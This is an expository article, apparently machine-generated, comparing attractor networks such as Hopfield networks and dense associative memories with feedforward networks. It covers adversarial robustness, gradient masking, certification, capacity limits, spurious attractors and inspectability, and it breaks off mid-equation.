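# Attractor Networks and Feedforward Networks: Robustness and Inspectability Compared

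## Computing by settling and computing in one pass

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a feedforward network, the numbers go through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops, and the last layer holds the answer. Some networks with loops compute by settling. They repeat the same update until their state stops changing, and that final state is the answer. The Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982, is the classic example. Image classifiers, image restorers and puzzle solvers have since used the same idea.

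Researchers have long hoped that settling would make networks more robust and easier to understand. The two arguments for this are reasonable, but each has a flaw that already appears in networks with a single unit. The first is that if a network returns to the same state after a small push, small errors should not matter. The second is that a state that stays put should be easier to study than activity passing through forty layers.

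### Fixed points, basins and energy

A feedforward layer computes

hₗ₊₁ = Φ(Wₗhₗ + bₗ)

where hₗ is the activity of layer l, Wₗ is a matrix of weights, bₗ is a constant, and Φ is a curve such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A network with L layers does this L times and stops, whatever the input. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, a tutorial on settling networks, call this an explicit map from input to output. They contrast it with implicit computation, where the answer is wherever a dynamical system ends up.

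A dynamical system is a set of variables plus a rule for how they change over time, and its state is the list of their values at one moment. A state that the rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point, or equilibrium. Some fixed points are unstable, like a ball resting on top of a hill until someone touches it. The useful fixed points are attractors. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest attractor is one stable fixed point, but an attractor can also be a ring of stable states or a cycle that the network repeats forever. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

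Many settling networks have an energy function, a number E(z) attached to each state z that never rises as the network settles. The cleanest way to get one is to let the state move straight downhill:

dz/dt = −∇E(z)

The gradient ∇E points in the direction in which E rises fastest, so the minus sign sends the state the opposite way. By the chain rule, the energy then changes at the rate

dE/dt = ∇E · dz/dt = −‖∇E‖²

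A squared length is never negative, so the energy falls everywhere except at the fixed points, where the gradient is zero. The fixed points at the bottoms of the valleys are attractors. Control engineers call this kind of energy function a Lyapunov function and use it to prove that a system is stable.

A network with loops does not necessarily have an energy function. For networks of Hopfield's type, Montanari and colleagues derive the decrease in energy by assuming that the weights are symmetric, meaning that unit i acts on unit j exactly as strongly as j acts on i. Without symmetry, an energy function may not exist, and the network may cycle or behave chaotically. Even when energy does decrease, the landscape can have spurious attractors, which are valleys that correspond to neither a stored pattern nor a correct answer. A network that reaches one settles there just as it would in a correct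 valley.

### Training is a separate choice

A network's weights stay fixed while it settles. Training, which is slower, changes the weights. In an energy-based network, this reshapes the energy landscape so that the valleys lie where the designer wants them.

Feedforward networks almost always learn by gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces it. Most modern attractor networks also learn from gradients. Equilibrium propagation, for example, lets the network settle, nudges the output slightly towards the right answer, and lets it settle again. In the limit of a tiny nudge, the difference between the two settled states gives the exact gradient of the error. Montanari and colleagues point out that even the old Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between units that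 are active together, amounts to gradient descent on a simple quadratic energy. In their view, these methods differ more in how they compute the gradient than in what they optimise.

When an experiment compares a settling network trained one way with a feedforward network trained another way, any difference in robustness could come from the type of network or from the training.

### What a basin can and cannot erase

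Intuitively, attractor networks should be robust because if a clean input and a slightly corrupted one lie in the same basin, both end at the same attractor, which removes the corruption. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, 2021) makes this argument for image classifiers with stable equilibria, in which a slightly perturbed input should converge to the same solution as the original.

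The argument leaves open how the input enters the network. It can set the starting state and then disappear, or it can be held fixed (clamped) throughout settling, so that it affects every update and helps determine where the fixed points lie. Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024), in *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks*, complain that the literature on memory networks conflates the two. The textbook account treats a noisy cue as the starting state without explaining how an outside signal sets that state. If the signal stays on instead, it can distort the landscape until the valleys match no stored memory. In their simulations, a standard Hopfield network with a constant, mixed input settled into a blend of memories and retrieved none exactly. Switching the input on briefly and then releasing the network did work, but each new input erased whatever the network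 had been holding. A follow-up, *A Dynamical Theory of Sequential Retrieval in Input-Driven Hopfield Networks* (2026), repeats the complaint, so the conflation is still common.

One unit is enough to see how much hangs on this. Take a network whose state is a single number z, with the update

z ← az + x

where x is a clamped input and a lies between 0 and 1. After t steps from a starting state z₀, the state is

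zₜ = aᵗz₀ + x(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹)

The starting state appears only in the first term, which shrinks towards zero as aᵗ does, so any error in the starting state dies out. The input appears in the second term, which grows towards x/(1 − a). A change in x has a lasting effect because it enters again at every step, and it moves the settled state by 1/(1 − a) times the change.

| a | Steps until a starting error falls below 0.1% of its size | Shift in the settled state when x changes by 0.01 |
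|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1.00 |

This network's energy function, E(z) = ½(1 − a)z² − xz, is a bowl. The weight a sets how steep the bowl is, and the input x tilts it. At a = 0.9 the network magnifies a change in its input tenfold, even though it has a single attractor whose basin is the whole line, which by the usual picture is as stable as a network can be. A wire that copied x to the output would not magnify the change.

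Magnification by itself is not a weakness, because the network magnifies the signal by the same factor as the error. The trouble starts with many units. A large network has many directions in which the input can change, each with its own magnification. The useful signal may lie along a direction with a factor of 2 while an attacker picks one with a factor of 10. (The matrix form of 1/(1 − a) governs this, and it becomes important for deep equilibrium models.)

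A bowl has only one valley, so it can store only one thing at a time. A memory or a classifier that answers by its choice of attractor needs several, and several valleys have borders between them. The smallest example is

z ← tanh(2z + x)

starting from z = 0. With x = 0 this update has three fixed points: stable ones near +0.96 and −0.96, and an unstable one at 0, exactly on the border. Now clamp the input at x = +0.01. The state goes 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.30, 0.54, 0.80, 0.92 and comes to rest near +0.96. With x = −0.01 it takes the mirror-image route to −0.96. A difference of 0.02 in the input has become a difference of 1.92 in the answer, a magnification of 96.

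When the same network starts at +0.96 instead of 0, moving x from +0.01 to −0.01 shifts the settled state by only about 0.002. The state leaves the upper attractor only if x falls below about −0.53, where that attractor ceases to exist. So the same update rule shrinks a disturbance tenfold inside a basin and multiplies it almost a hundredfold at the border. The network's robustness therefore depends on how far typical inputs lie from a border, which the presence of attractors does not determine.

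Feedforward classifiers also have borders. Like any classifier, they assign one label to a whole region of inputs, so small errors in an input well inside a region don't change its label. An attractor network is more robust only if its borders lie farther from real inputs than those of a comparable feedforward network.

### Noise, attacks and proofs

How far away a border seems to be depends on the test used to find it. The mildest test adds random noise. A harsher one uses an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change chosen to make the network err. A network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under an adversarial perturbation too small to see. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that, when the border is not too curved, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it changes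 the label, where d is the number of input values. This is because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly parallel to the border, so noise moves the input only slightly towards it. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, so the factor is about 55.

Random testing also misses rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching. They therefore ask that every robustness claim include a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For images, the attacker may usually change each pixel value by at most ε, often 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Robust accuracy is the share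 of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the stated attack and limit.

A white-box attack has full access to the network, including its weights. A black-box attack can only send it inputs and look at the outputs. Two attacks recur throughout the literature:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's error and moves the image back inside the allowed limit after each step.
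- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines three white-box attacks and one black-box attack and has no settings to tune.

Mądry and colleagues also turned their attack into a training method called adversarial training, which finds the worst perturbation of the training image at each step and teaches the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried in 2017, and the approach has held up where most others failed. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. A version of AutoAttack that used slightly more computation lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one model, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

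Many of those inflated numbers came from gradient masking. PGD and related attacks use the gradient to choose how to change the input. If the gradient is zero, noisy or wrong, the attack fails, and the network looks robust even though a damaging perturbation exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several causes, including operations that have no proper derivative and random steps inside the network, both of which can mask gradients without anyone intending to deceive.

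Settling networks are unusually prone to misleading gradients. For example, when the tanh unit starts from 0 with x = +0.01, its settled state has a slope of only about 0.1 with respect to x. An attacker using that slope would estimate that x must change by about 10 to bring the state down to zero, but lowering x by slightly more than 0.01 sends the state to −0.96. The slope is misleading because it only measures how the settled state shifts within its current basin, and the basin's boundary is nearby. In one dimension an attacker could try both directions, but with 3,072 dimensions a misleading gradient is a real obstacle. Gradients can also vanish or explode when they pass back through many updates.

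The remedy is an adaptive attack, which takes work because someone must design it against the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) breaks thirteen defences, even though nearly all their inventors had tried adaptive attacks of their own, and concludes that such attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack remains the usual benchmark in 2026, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes, but Croce and Hein themselves offered it as a minimum test.

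A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the output, so certified accuracy is a lower limit. For example, the unit z ← az + x settles at x/(1 − a), and its answer might be the sign of that state. An input change of size δ moves the state by δ/(1 − a), so no change smaller than |x| can flip the answer. The factor 1/(1 − a) is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify a change in its input.

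Real networks are much harder to verify. For some families of networks, any exact method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case, according to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026). Faster methods replace the network with a looser approximation and sometimes fail to prove things that are true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes verification as an open problem. One of its benchmarks uses image transformers cut down to two or three layers, with about 60% accuracy on clean images, and requires proofs for perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. Another uses a network with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change.

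### Three meanings of "inspectable"

The claim that settled networks are easier to inspect runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same network.

An attractor network's stored contents are easier to inspect than a feedforward classifier's. In a Hopfield network with Hebbian weights, a known formula turns the patterns into the weight matrix, and each stored pattern should be a local energy minimum. One can check this by starting the network at a pattern and seeing whether it stays there. A feedforward classifier has no comparable list of contents. Minima that nobody put into a Hopfield network are harder to find, because a large network has far too many states to try them all.

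An energy function partly explains why a settling network produced a given output, since each step toward the final state lowered the energy. It does not show which pixels mattered or why the energy landscape has its shape. When the weights come from gradient training on a million images, that shape may be as opaque as the layers of any deep network. One can also record a settling network's whole path, but a feedforward network's layers can be recorded just as easily.

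Whether one can prove a useful bound on a network's sensitivity to its input depends much more on its equations than on whether a person can understand the network, and either is possible without the other. Certain conditions on the weights guarantee that each clamped input has exactly one equilibrium, which every starting state flows to. A stronger condition, contraction, makes any two trajectories approach each other exponentially fast, as they do in z ← az + x, and this implies a bound on input sensitivity. But a network with one equilibrium per input cannot use a choice between attractors as its memory.

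### What each side expects

Montanari and colleagues make the optimistic case for energy-based networks well. They object that nobody can explain mechanistically how the features inside a deep network produce its output, which makes such networks hard to rely on where safety matters. In an energy-based network, the information is stored in the energy landscape, and a designer can study stability and convergence through one function. They hope for systems that are "interpretable, reliable, scalable, and biologically plausible". Their best example is a memory built from coupled oscillators, in which a single coupling strength determines which patterns are stable. At a suitable setting, the desired patterns are stable and all other binary patterns, the spurious ones, are not. This gives designers a kind of control over what the network stores that designers of feedforward networks don't have.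 But the result covers only stored patterns and starting states, and it leaves open what happens to a classifier when an attacker edits a clamped image.

Sceptics think the gains reported for classifiers come from something else, possibly the use of weak attacks in testing. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a provably stable network that did remarkably well against PGD, then traced its success largely to gradient masking in their own numerical solver.

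Training is the other possible source of the robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defences that run an iterative computation on each input, and found that all nine papers had overstated their robust accuracy. One of the defences was Kang's network of stable equilibria, whose reported robust accuracy of 57.76% on CIFAR-10 fell to 52.2% under a better attack. The underlying adversarially trained network scored 53.9% without the settling layer, so it was already robust, and adding the layer made it slightly less so. This is strong evidence about Kang's design but weaker evidence about attractors in general, since seven of the nine defences clean up the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and only Kang's relies on equilibria designed to be stable.

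## The Hopfield network: error correction and spurious attractors

The Hopfield network suits the basin argument best because its input only sets the starting state. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. His example was a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should bring back the full entry, and ideally so should the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)". His network can do this for a limited number of items, but it sometimes settles on items that nobody stored.

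### The model and its energy

The network has N units, each in state +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. (Hopfield used 0 and 1. The ±1 version is now standard and, as he noted, stores about twice as much at the same accuracy.) A pattern is a list of N such values. To store P patterns, one sets the weights to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ ξᵢᵏ ξⱼᵏ, with wᵢᵢ = 0

where ξᵢᵏ is the value of unit i in pattern k (the k is a label, not a power). Two units that agree in most patterns get a positive weight, and two that mostly disagree get a negative one. This is the Hebbian rule, and it is all the training there is. Nothing in it checks whether the network can recall the patterns afterwards.

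To recall a pattern, one sets the units to a damaged version of it and then updates them one at a time in random order. Each update computes the unit's local field,

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

where sⱼ is the current state of unit j, and gives unit i the sign of its field. A unit whose field is exactly zero stays as it is. Recall ends when no unit would change. For hardware, Hopfield suggested holding the known bits fixed while the others adjust, which would make that part of the input a clamped one.

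The energy is

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Suppose unit i flips. Because the weights are symmetric, the energy terms that contain sᵢ add up to −sᵢhᵢ. Because wᵢᵢ = 0, the field hᵢ does not change when sᵢ does. Before the flip, sᵢ and hᵢ had opposite signs, so −sᵢhᵢ was +|hᵢ|. Afterwards it is −|hᵢ|, so the flip lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. The network therefore can never return to a state it has left, and because it has finitely many states, it must stop.

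The proof needs both one-at-a-time updates and symmetric weights. Suppose two units joined by a positive weight start at +1 and −1. If both update at once, each takes the other's old state, and they swap values forever. If one updates first, it takes the other's value and neither changes again. *Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026), an introduction for physics students, points out that simultaneous updates with symmetric weights can produce such two-step cycles in networks of any size. Hopfield tried random asymmetric weights in networks of 30 units. Most runs still settled, but some alternated between two states and others wandered chaotically around one state.

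### Crosstalk and the capacity limit

The local field is easier to understand in terms of overlaps. The overlap of the current state with pattern k is

mₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢᵏ sᵢ

which is 1 if the two are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if every value is reversed. Substituting the Hebbian weights into the field gives

hᵢ = Σₖ ξᵢᵏ mₖ

Every stored pattern pulls each unit i towards the pattern's value for that unit, with a strength equal to the pattern's overlap with the current state. Each overlap now leaves out unit i itself.

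Now start the network exactly at pattern 1. That pattern's pull is the signal, and it has strength 1. The pulls of all the others are the crosstalk. If the patterns are random, the crosstalk is a sum of roughly NP coin tosses, each worth +1/N or −1/N, so it follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation √(P/N). A unit flips wrongly if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1, which happens with probability

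½[1 − erf(√(N/2P))]

where erf, the error function, gives areas under the bell curve. With 1,000 units, this comes to about 0.08% at 100 patterns and 0.36% at 138. On average, that is fewer than one wrong value per pattern in the first case and fewer than four in the second.

Hopfield's 0/1 units have noisier fields. For 100 units and 10 patterns, he calculated an error rate of 0.91% per unit and therefore expected about 40% of the patterns to be perfectly stable. In his simulation, about 60% were. With 15 patterns, half stayed close to their stored states and the rest drifted far away, so he estimated a limit of about 0.15N patterns for N units.

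An error rate of 0.36% hardly looks like a catastrophe, and yet recall collapses at about that point. The reason is that the formula covers only the first update. Each wrong unit weakens the signal everywhere and can strengthen the pull of other patterns, which may flip more units. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky worked out where this feedback ends in 1985. In their theory, the settled overlap m with the right pattern satisfies

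m = erf(m/√(2αr)), with r = 1/(1 − C)²

α is the load P/N, and αr is the variance of the crosstalk after settling. C is twice the density of units whose field is so close to zero that a small change in it would flip them. If there are no such units, C is 0, r is 1 and the variance is P/N, as before. At a load of 0.138, r is about 1.5.

| Patterns per 1,000 units | Wrong after the first update | Wrong after settling (large networks) |
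|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 138 | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| 150 | 0.49% | no stable state near the pattern |

Just above 0.138 the equations lose their solution with m near 1, so the network goes abruptly from about 98% correct to useless. The calculation relied on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, warn that it can give incorrect results for networks without noise. The error seems small in this case, because later refinements moved the limit only from 0.1379 to 0.1382, and simulations put it near 0.145.

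The network can store fewer patterns if recall must be perfect. Komlos and Paturi cite a proof by McEliece and colleagues that all the patterns are almost certainly stable, without a single wrong value, if P is below N/(4 ln N), which is 36 patterns for 1,000 units.

All of these figures assume random patterns, but real data are not random. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, explain that a state close to one of several correlated patterns also overlaps with the others, so they all pull on it. Even a mild bias can cause many errors. If 60% of the values in every pattern are +1, any two patterns have an overlap of only about 0.04. But with 100 patterns in 1,000 units, their small effects add up to an average push of about 0.8 towards +1, and about a third of the units that should be −1 flip at the first update.

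Similar patterns can also merge. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units, two of them similar. When these two differed in 30 values, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, the network usually still had two separate stable states, but these had shifted away from the stored patterns. When they differed in 10, the two states had often merged into one.

### Attractors that nobody stored

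Kleinfeld's lecture notes *Recurrent neuronal networks* (2021), based on a textbook by Hertz, Krogh and Palmer, describe three kinds of spurious attractors: reversed patterns, mixtures and spin-glass states.

Reversed patterns are the least troublesome spurious attractors. Flipping every unit leaves each product sᵢsⱼ unchanged, so a reversed pattern has the same energy as the stored one and is just as stable. One can reserve one unit as a sign bit, set to +1 in every stored pattern, and flip the whole output whenever that unit is −1.

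Mixtures are states that several patterns hold in place together. Take three random patterns a, b and c, and let each unit follow the majority:

sᵢ = sgn(aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ)

At any unit, all three patterns agree with probability ¼, and each of the three is the odd one out with probability ¼. The majority therefore matches a in three quarters of the units and differs in the rest, an overlap of ¾ − ¼ = ½. The same holds for b and c. Apart from crosstalk, the field at unit i is then

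hᵢ = ½(aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ)

The field has the same sign as sᵢ, so no unit changes and the mixture is stable. In three quarters of the units, however, the field has a strength of only ½, compared with 1 at a stored pattern, so less crosstalk can reverse its sign. According to Kleinfeld, even the most stable mixtures disappear above a load of about 0.03. Mixtures of an even number of equally weighted patterns are not stable because ties leave some units with no field.

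Except in the simplest cases, earlier work on mixtures relied on simulations and non-rigorous calculations. *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks* (Gayrard, 2025) gives an explicit recipe for mixtures of any fixed odd number of patterns. In an equal mixture of five, the overlap with each pattern is ⅜. An unequal mixture of five has overlaps of ½, ½, ¼, ¼ and ¼. Gayrard proves that these mixtures are fixed points in large networks as long as P stays below a constant times N/ln N. The limit for perfect recall of the stored patterns has the same form, with a different constant.

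Storing fewer patterns makes the remaining mixtures more stable, because there is less crosstalk to disturb them. It also reduces the number of mixtures, which for mixtures of n patterns grows as Pⁿ, where P is the number of stored patterns. Ten stored patterns still allow 960 three-pattern mixtures, since there are 120 ways to choose the patterns and eight ways to choose their signs. Gayrard conjectures that in this range the only local minima are mixtures, counting each stored pattern as a one-pattern mixture, but the proofs do not rule out others.

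Spin-glass states, named after disordered magnets, appear at higher loads and do not resemble any small group of stored patterns. When the load is low, the stored patterns are the deepest valleys. As the load approaches the limit, spin-glass states become deeper than the stored patterns, but the network can still recall a pattern if it starts near it.

A count of spurious attractors doesn't tell us how often a network ends up in one. Hopfield started networks of 30 units, each storing five patterns, from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its reverse, 10% in a stable state with no obvious meaning and 5% very near a stored pattern. Some stored patterns attracted 20 times as many runs as others. These are tiny networks, and Komlos and Paturi proved that large ones can have exponentially many extraneous stable states, which attract nearby states much as the stored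 patterns do. (Spurious states also turn up in image-generating diffusion models, and puzzle-solving networks can settle on wrong answers.)

### Random errors and chosen errors

Flipping a random fraction f of the units in pattern a lowers the overlap with a to 1 − 2f and leaves the overlaps with the other patterns near zero. In a network of 1,000 units with only three stored patterns, a still has by far the largest overlap even after 400 random flips, so the network recovers it. Hopfield's small networks were closer to capacity and tolerated fewer errors. With five patterns in 30 units, they reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time after up to five changes, but only about 20% of the time after twelve.

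An attacker who knows the patterns can do much better than chance. In a quarter of the units, b and c agree with each other and differ from a. Flipping a unit there moves the state away from a and towards both b and c. After a fraction f of such flips, the overlaps are 1 − 2f, 2f and 2f, and the field at the remaining units in that quarter is

hᵢ = aᵢ(1 − 2f − 2f − 2f) = aᵢ(1 − 6f)

Once f exceeds one sixth, the field on that quarter of the units points away from a. The remaining units in the quarter then flip too, and the network settles in the three-pattern mixture. So flipping about 167 well-chosen units out of 1,000 prevents the network from recalling a, even though it can recover from 400 random flips. The gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations described in Section 1 therefore appears even in a network with three memories and a proven energy function.

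Komlos and Paturi proved that a large network storing fewer than N/(4 ln N) patterns corrects every possible set of errors in up to 2.4% of its units, including deliberately chosen ones. The number of simultaneous updates it needs grows only as log log N. This result works like a certificate, but it holds only for large N and with high probability over the choice of random patterns. The mixture attack shows that no such guarantee can cover errors in much more than 17% of the units.

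A simple feedforward network is guaranteed to correct a wider range of errors. It has one unit per stored pattern, each unit computes its pattern's overlap with the input, and the network returns the pattern with the largest overlap. Random patterns differ from one another in about half their values, so this network corrects any set of errors in up to nearly a quarter of the input, and it never returns a mixture of patterns. Caprioti and colleagues object that comparing an input with every stored item becomes slow as the collection grows. That is true of a large database, but a Hopfield network can't store one. The number of patterns P must stay below 0.138N, so comparing an input with all of them takes PN multiplications, fewer than the N² needed to update every Hopfield unit once.

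The Hopfield network tolerates damage to its own parts better than the feedforward network does. When Hopfield replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1, the number of patterns the network could store at a given error rate fell by only about a third. Removing one of the two directions of every connection lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2, but the network still had stable states. In the feedforward network, each pattern depends on a single unit, so losing that unit erases the pattern.

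### Remedies and their costs

One way to get rid of mixtures is to add noise. Instead of always following its field, each unit takes the value +1 with probability

1/(1 + exp(−2hᵢ/T))

where T is called the temperature. At T = 0 this is the original rule, and at high temperatures the units flip almost at random. A moderate amount of noise can shake the network out of a shallow valley. When the load is very low, the mixtures lose their stability above T = 0.46, while the stored patterns last until T = 1, so there is a range of temperatures with memories and no mixtures. But the network then never comes fully to rest. At T = 0.5 about 2% of its units are wrong at any moment, and the maximum load shrinks as the temperature rises.

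Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer proposed unlearning in 1983. One starts the network from a random state, lets it settle in some state s, and then applies a little of the Hebbian rule in reverse:

wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ − (ε/N) sᵢsⱼ

with ε a small number. The method never has to recognise a spurious state, because on average it harms mixtures more than patterns. Suppose that repeated rounds subtract a three-pattern mixture with a total strength of x. The weakest fields holding the mixture in place fall from ½ to ½ − x. The mixture's overlap with each of its patterns is only ½, so the weakest fields at those patterns fall from 1 to 1 − x/2. At x = ½ the mixture is no longer stable, while the patterns still have fields of at least ¾.

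Unlearning requires a complete settling run for every small subtraction, and there may be thousands of mixtures. Some runs end in a stored pattern, and the subtraction then weakens that pattern instead of a mixture, so too much unlearning erases the memory. Gayrard notes that the case for unlearning still rests on simulations and non-rigorous theory, and hopes that an explicit list of mixtures will make proofs possible.

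Yampolskaya and Mehta describe Kanter and Sompolinsky's projection rule for correlated patterns. It inserts the inverse of the matrix of overlaps between patterns into the Hebbian formula, which cancels the crosstalk exactly. Each stored pattern is then a fixed point, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. But computing the inverse requires all the patterns at once, and adding one can change every weight. Storing patterns perfectly also doesn't guarantee error correction. With N independent patterns, the rule gives a weight matrix that leaves every state unchanged, so all 2ᴺ states are stable and the network corrects no errors.

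Other changes address overload, in which adding Hebbian patterns beyond the limit makes all of them, old and new, irretrievable. Hopfield found that restricting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3 lets a network of 100 units keep its recent patterns and lose the old ones. He also found that with 0/1 units and a suitable threshold, inputs that resemble no stored pattern end in the all-zero state, which marks them as unfamiliar. *Simplicial Hopfield Networks* (Burns and Fukai, 2023) showed that connections joining three or more units raise the capacity itself, even when the total number of connections does not increase.

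Crosstalk can sometimes improve recall. Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks*, studied a network whose learning rule came from recordings of real neurons. Under this rule, the change in a connection depends separately on the activity of the sending neuron and that of the receiving neuron, and the receiving neuron's part is negative on average. Tiny overlaps with many unretrieved patterns then add up to a steady inhibiting current. It silences neurons that should be quiet during recall, which reduces the noise for all the others.

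With the current included, neurons that should be quiet made up 3–5% of those firing above half the maximum rate. Leaving the current out of the theory raised that share to 20–25% and sharply reduced the predicted capacity. Simulations with 300,000 neurons agreed with the full theory. In the classic Hopfield rule the corresponding average is zero, so there is no such benefit. The benefit comes from small overlaps during correct recall, rather than from spurious attractors. Benedetti and colleagues do not show that settling in a false memory is ever useful.

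### What one can read from the network

The list of patterns makes it easy to check what the network stores and also helps in interpreting a result. After the network settles, an overlap near 1 with a listed pattern means successful recall, and overlaps near ½ with three of them mean a mixture.

Even without the list, the energy can help distinguish stored patterns from mixtures. When P is much smaller than N, a stored pattern has an energy of about −0.5 per unit, ignoring a constant, and an equal mixture of three has −0.375. Gayrard proves that the mixtures in the explicit list all have energies above −0.5 and at most about −0.32. Near capacity this test fails, because spin-glass states can have lower energy than the stored patterns.

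The borders of the basins are much harder to determine. No simple formula gives them, and sampling can miss the few combinations of flips that lead out of a basin, as the mixture attack shows. If the update order is random, the borders are not sharp. Hopfield observed that the same ambiguous starting state could end in different memories on different runs, so near a border one can only give the probability of each outcome.

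Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a stable state of a Hopfield network with arbitrary symmetric weights is PLS-complete. PLS, short for polynomial local search, is a class of problems that ask for a solution that no single small change improves. A stable state is such a solution because no single flip lowers its energy. PLS-completeness means that a fast algorithm for finding stable states would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. They also showed that for some weights and starting states, every possible sequence of downhill flips is exponentially long.

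Those bad cases need weights of enormously different sizes, which the Hebbian rule does not produce. Its weights are whole multiples of 1/N between −P/N and P/N. The energy therefore lies between −PN/2 and PN/2, and each flip lowers it by at least 2/N, so the network must stop after at most PN²/2 flips. For 1,000 units and 100 patterns, this generous upper limit is 50 million flips. A Hebbian network therefore always reaches a stable state quickly. Listing all its stable states can be impractical, however, because a large network can have exponentially many.

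## Dense associative memory on handwritten digits

Crosstalk, the combined pull of many weakly matching patterns, limits how much a Hopfield network can store. A dense associative memory reduces crosstalk by using an energy function in which weak matches count for little. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, used one to classify handwritten digits, and a year later they reported that some versions of it resisted adversarial images. The classifier they tested never settles into a stable state, however, so this result does not show that attractor networks are robust.

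### A steeper energy

In terms of the overlaps mₖ between the current state and each stored pattern, the new energy is

E = −N Σₖ mₖⁿ

With n = 2 this is the Hopfield energy, apart from constants. Each unit in turn takes whichever value gives the lower energy. In a large network, that is the sign of

hᵢ = Σₖ ξᵢᵏ mₖⁿ⁻¹

In a dense associative memory, each stored pattern pulls on the network's state with a strength equal to its overlap with that state raised to the power n − 1, rather than the overlap itself as in a classical Hopfield network. Two random patterns of 1,000 values typically overlap by about 0.03. In a cubic network (n = 3), an unrelated pattern therefore pulls with a strength of about 0.001, compared with 1 for the right pattern.

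The standard deviation of the crosstalk falls from √(P/N) to √(3P)/N for the cubic network. With 1,000 units, a cubic network storing about 46,000 patterns makes as many errors at the first update as a Hopfield network storing 138. Capacity grows as Nⁿ⁻¹, but the constant depends on what counts as success. If the first update must be free of errors, the cubic network's capacity drops to about 24,000 patterns. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, calls a scaling law incomplete without its criterion. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, measured how many random patterns a cubic network could recall from 15% corruption in at least 95% of trials. The network could recall 450 patterns with 100 units and 16,915 with 500, which is slightly faster growth than N².

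In the smallest example, Krotov and Hopfield stored the four rows of the XOR truth table as patterns in a network of three units. XOR outputs +1 when exactly one of its two inputs is +1. With n = 2, all eight possible states have the same energy, so energy can't be used to separate correct rows from wrong ones. With n = 3, the four correct rows have an energy of about −2.7 and the four wrong ones about +2.7.

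This capacity requires more memory. A Hopfield network stores its patterns in N² weights and can discard the originals, but a dense memory in this form keeps every pattern and compares the state with each one. For 46,000 patterns of 1,000 values, it stores 46 million numbers. The feedforward comparison network in Section 2 makes the same comparisons, but only once.

As n grows, the best match dominates the sum and the two methods converge. The mixture attack from Section 2 succeeds once the fraction f of flipped units satisfies

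(1 − 2f)ⁿ⁻¹ < 2(2f)ⁿ⁻¹

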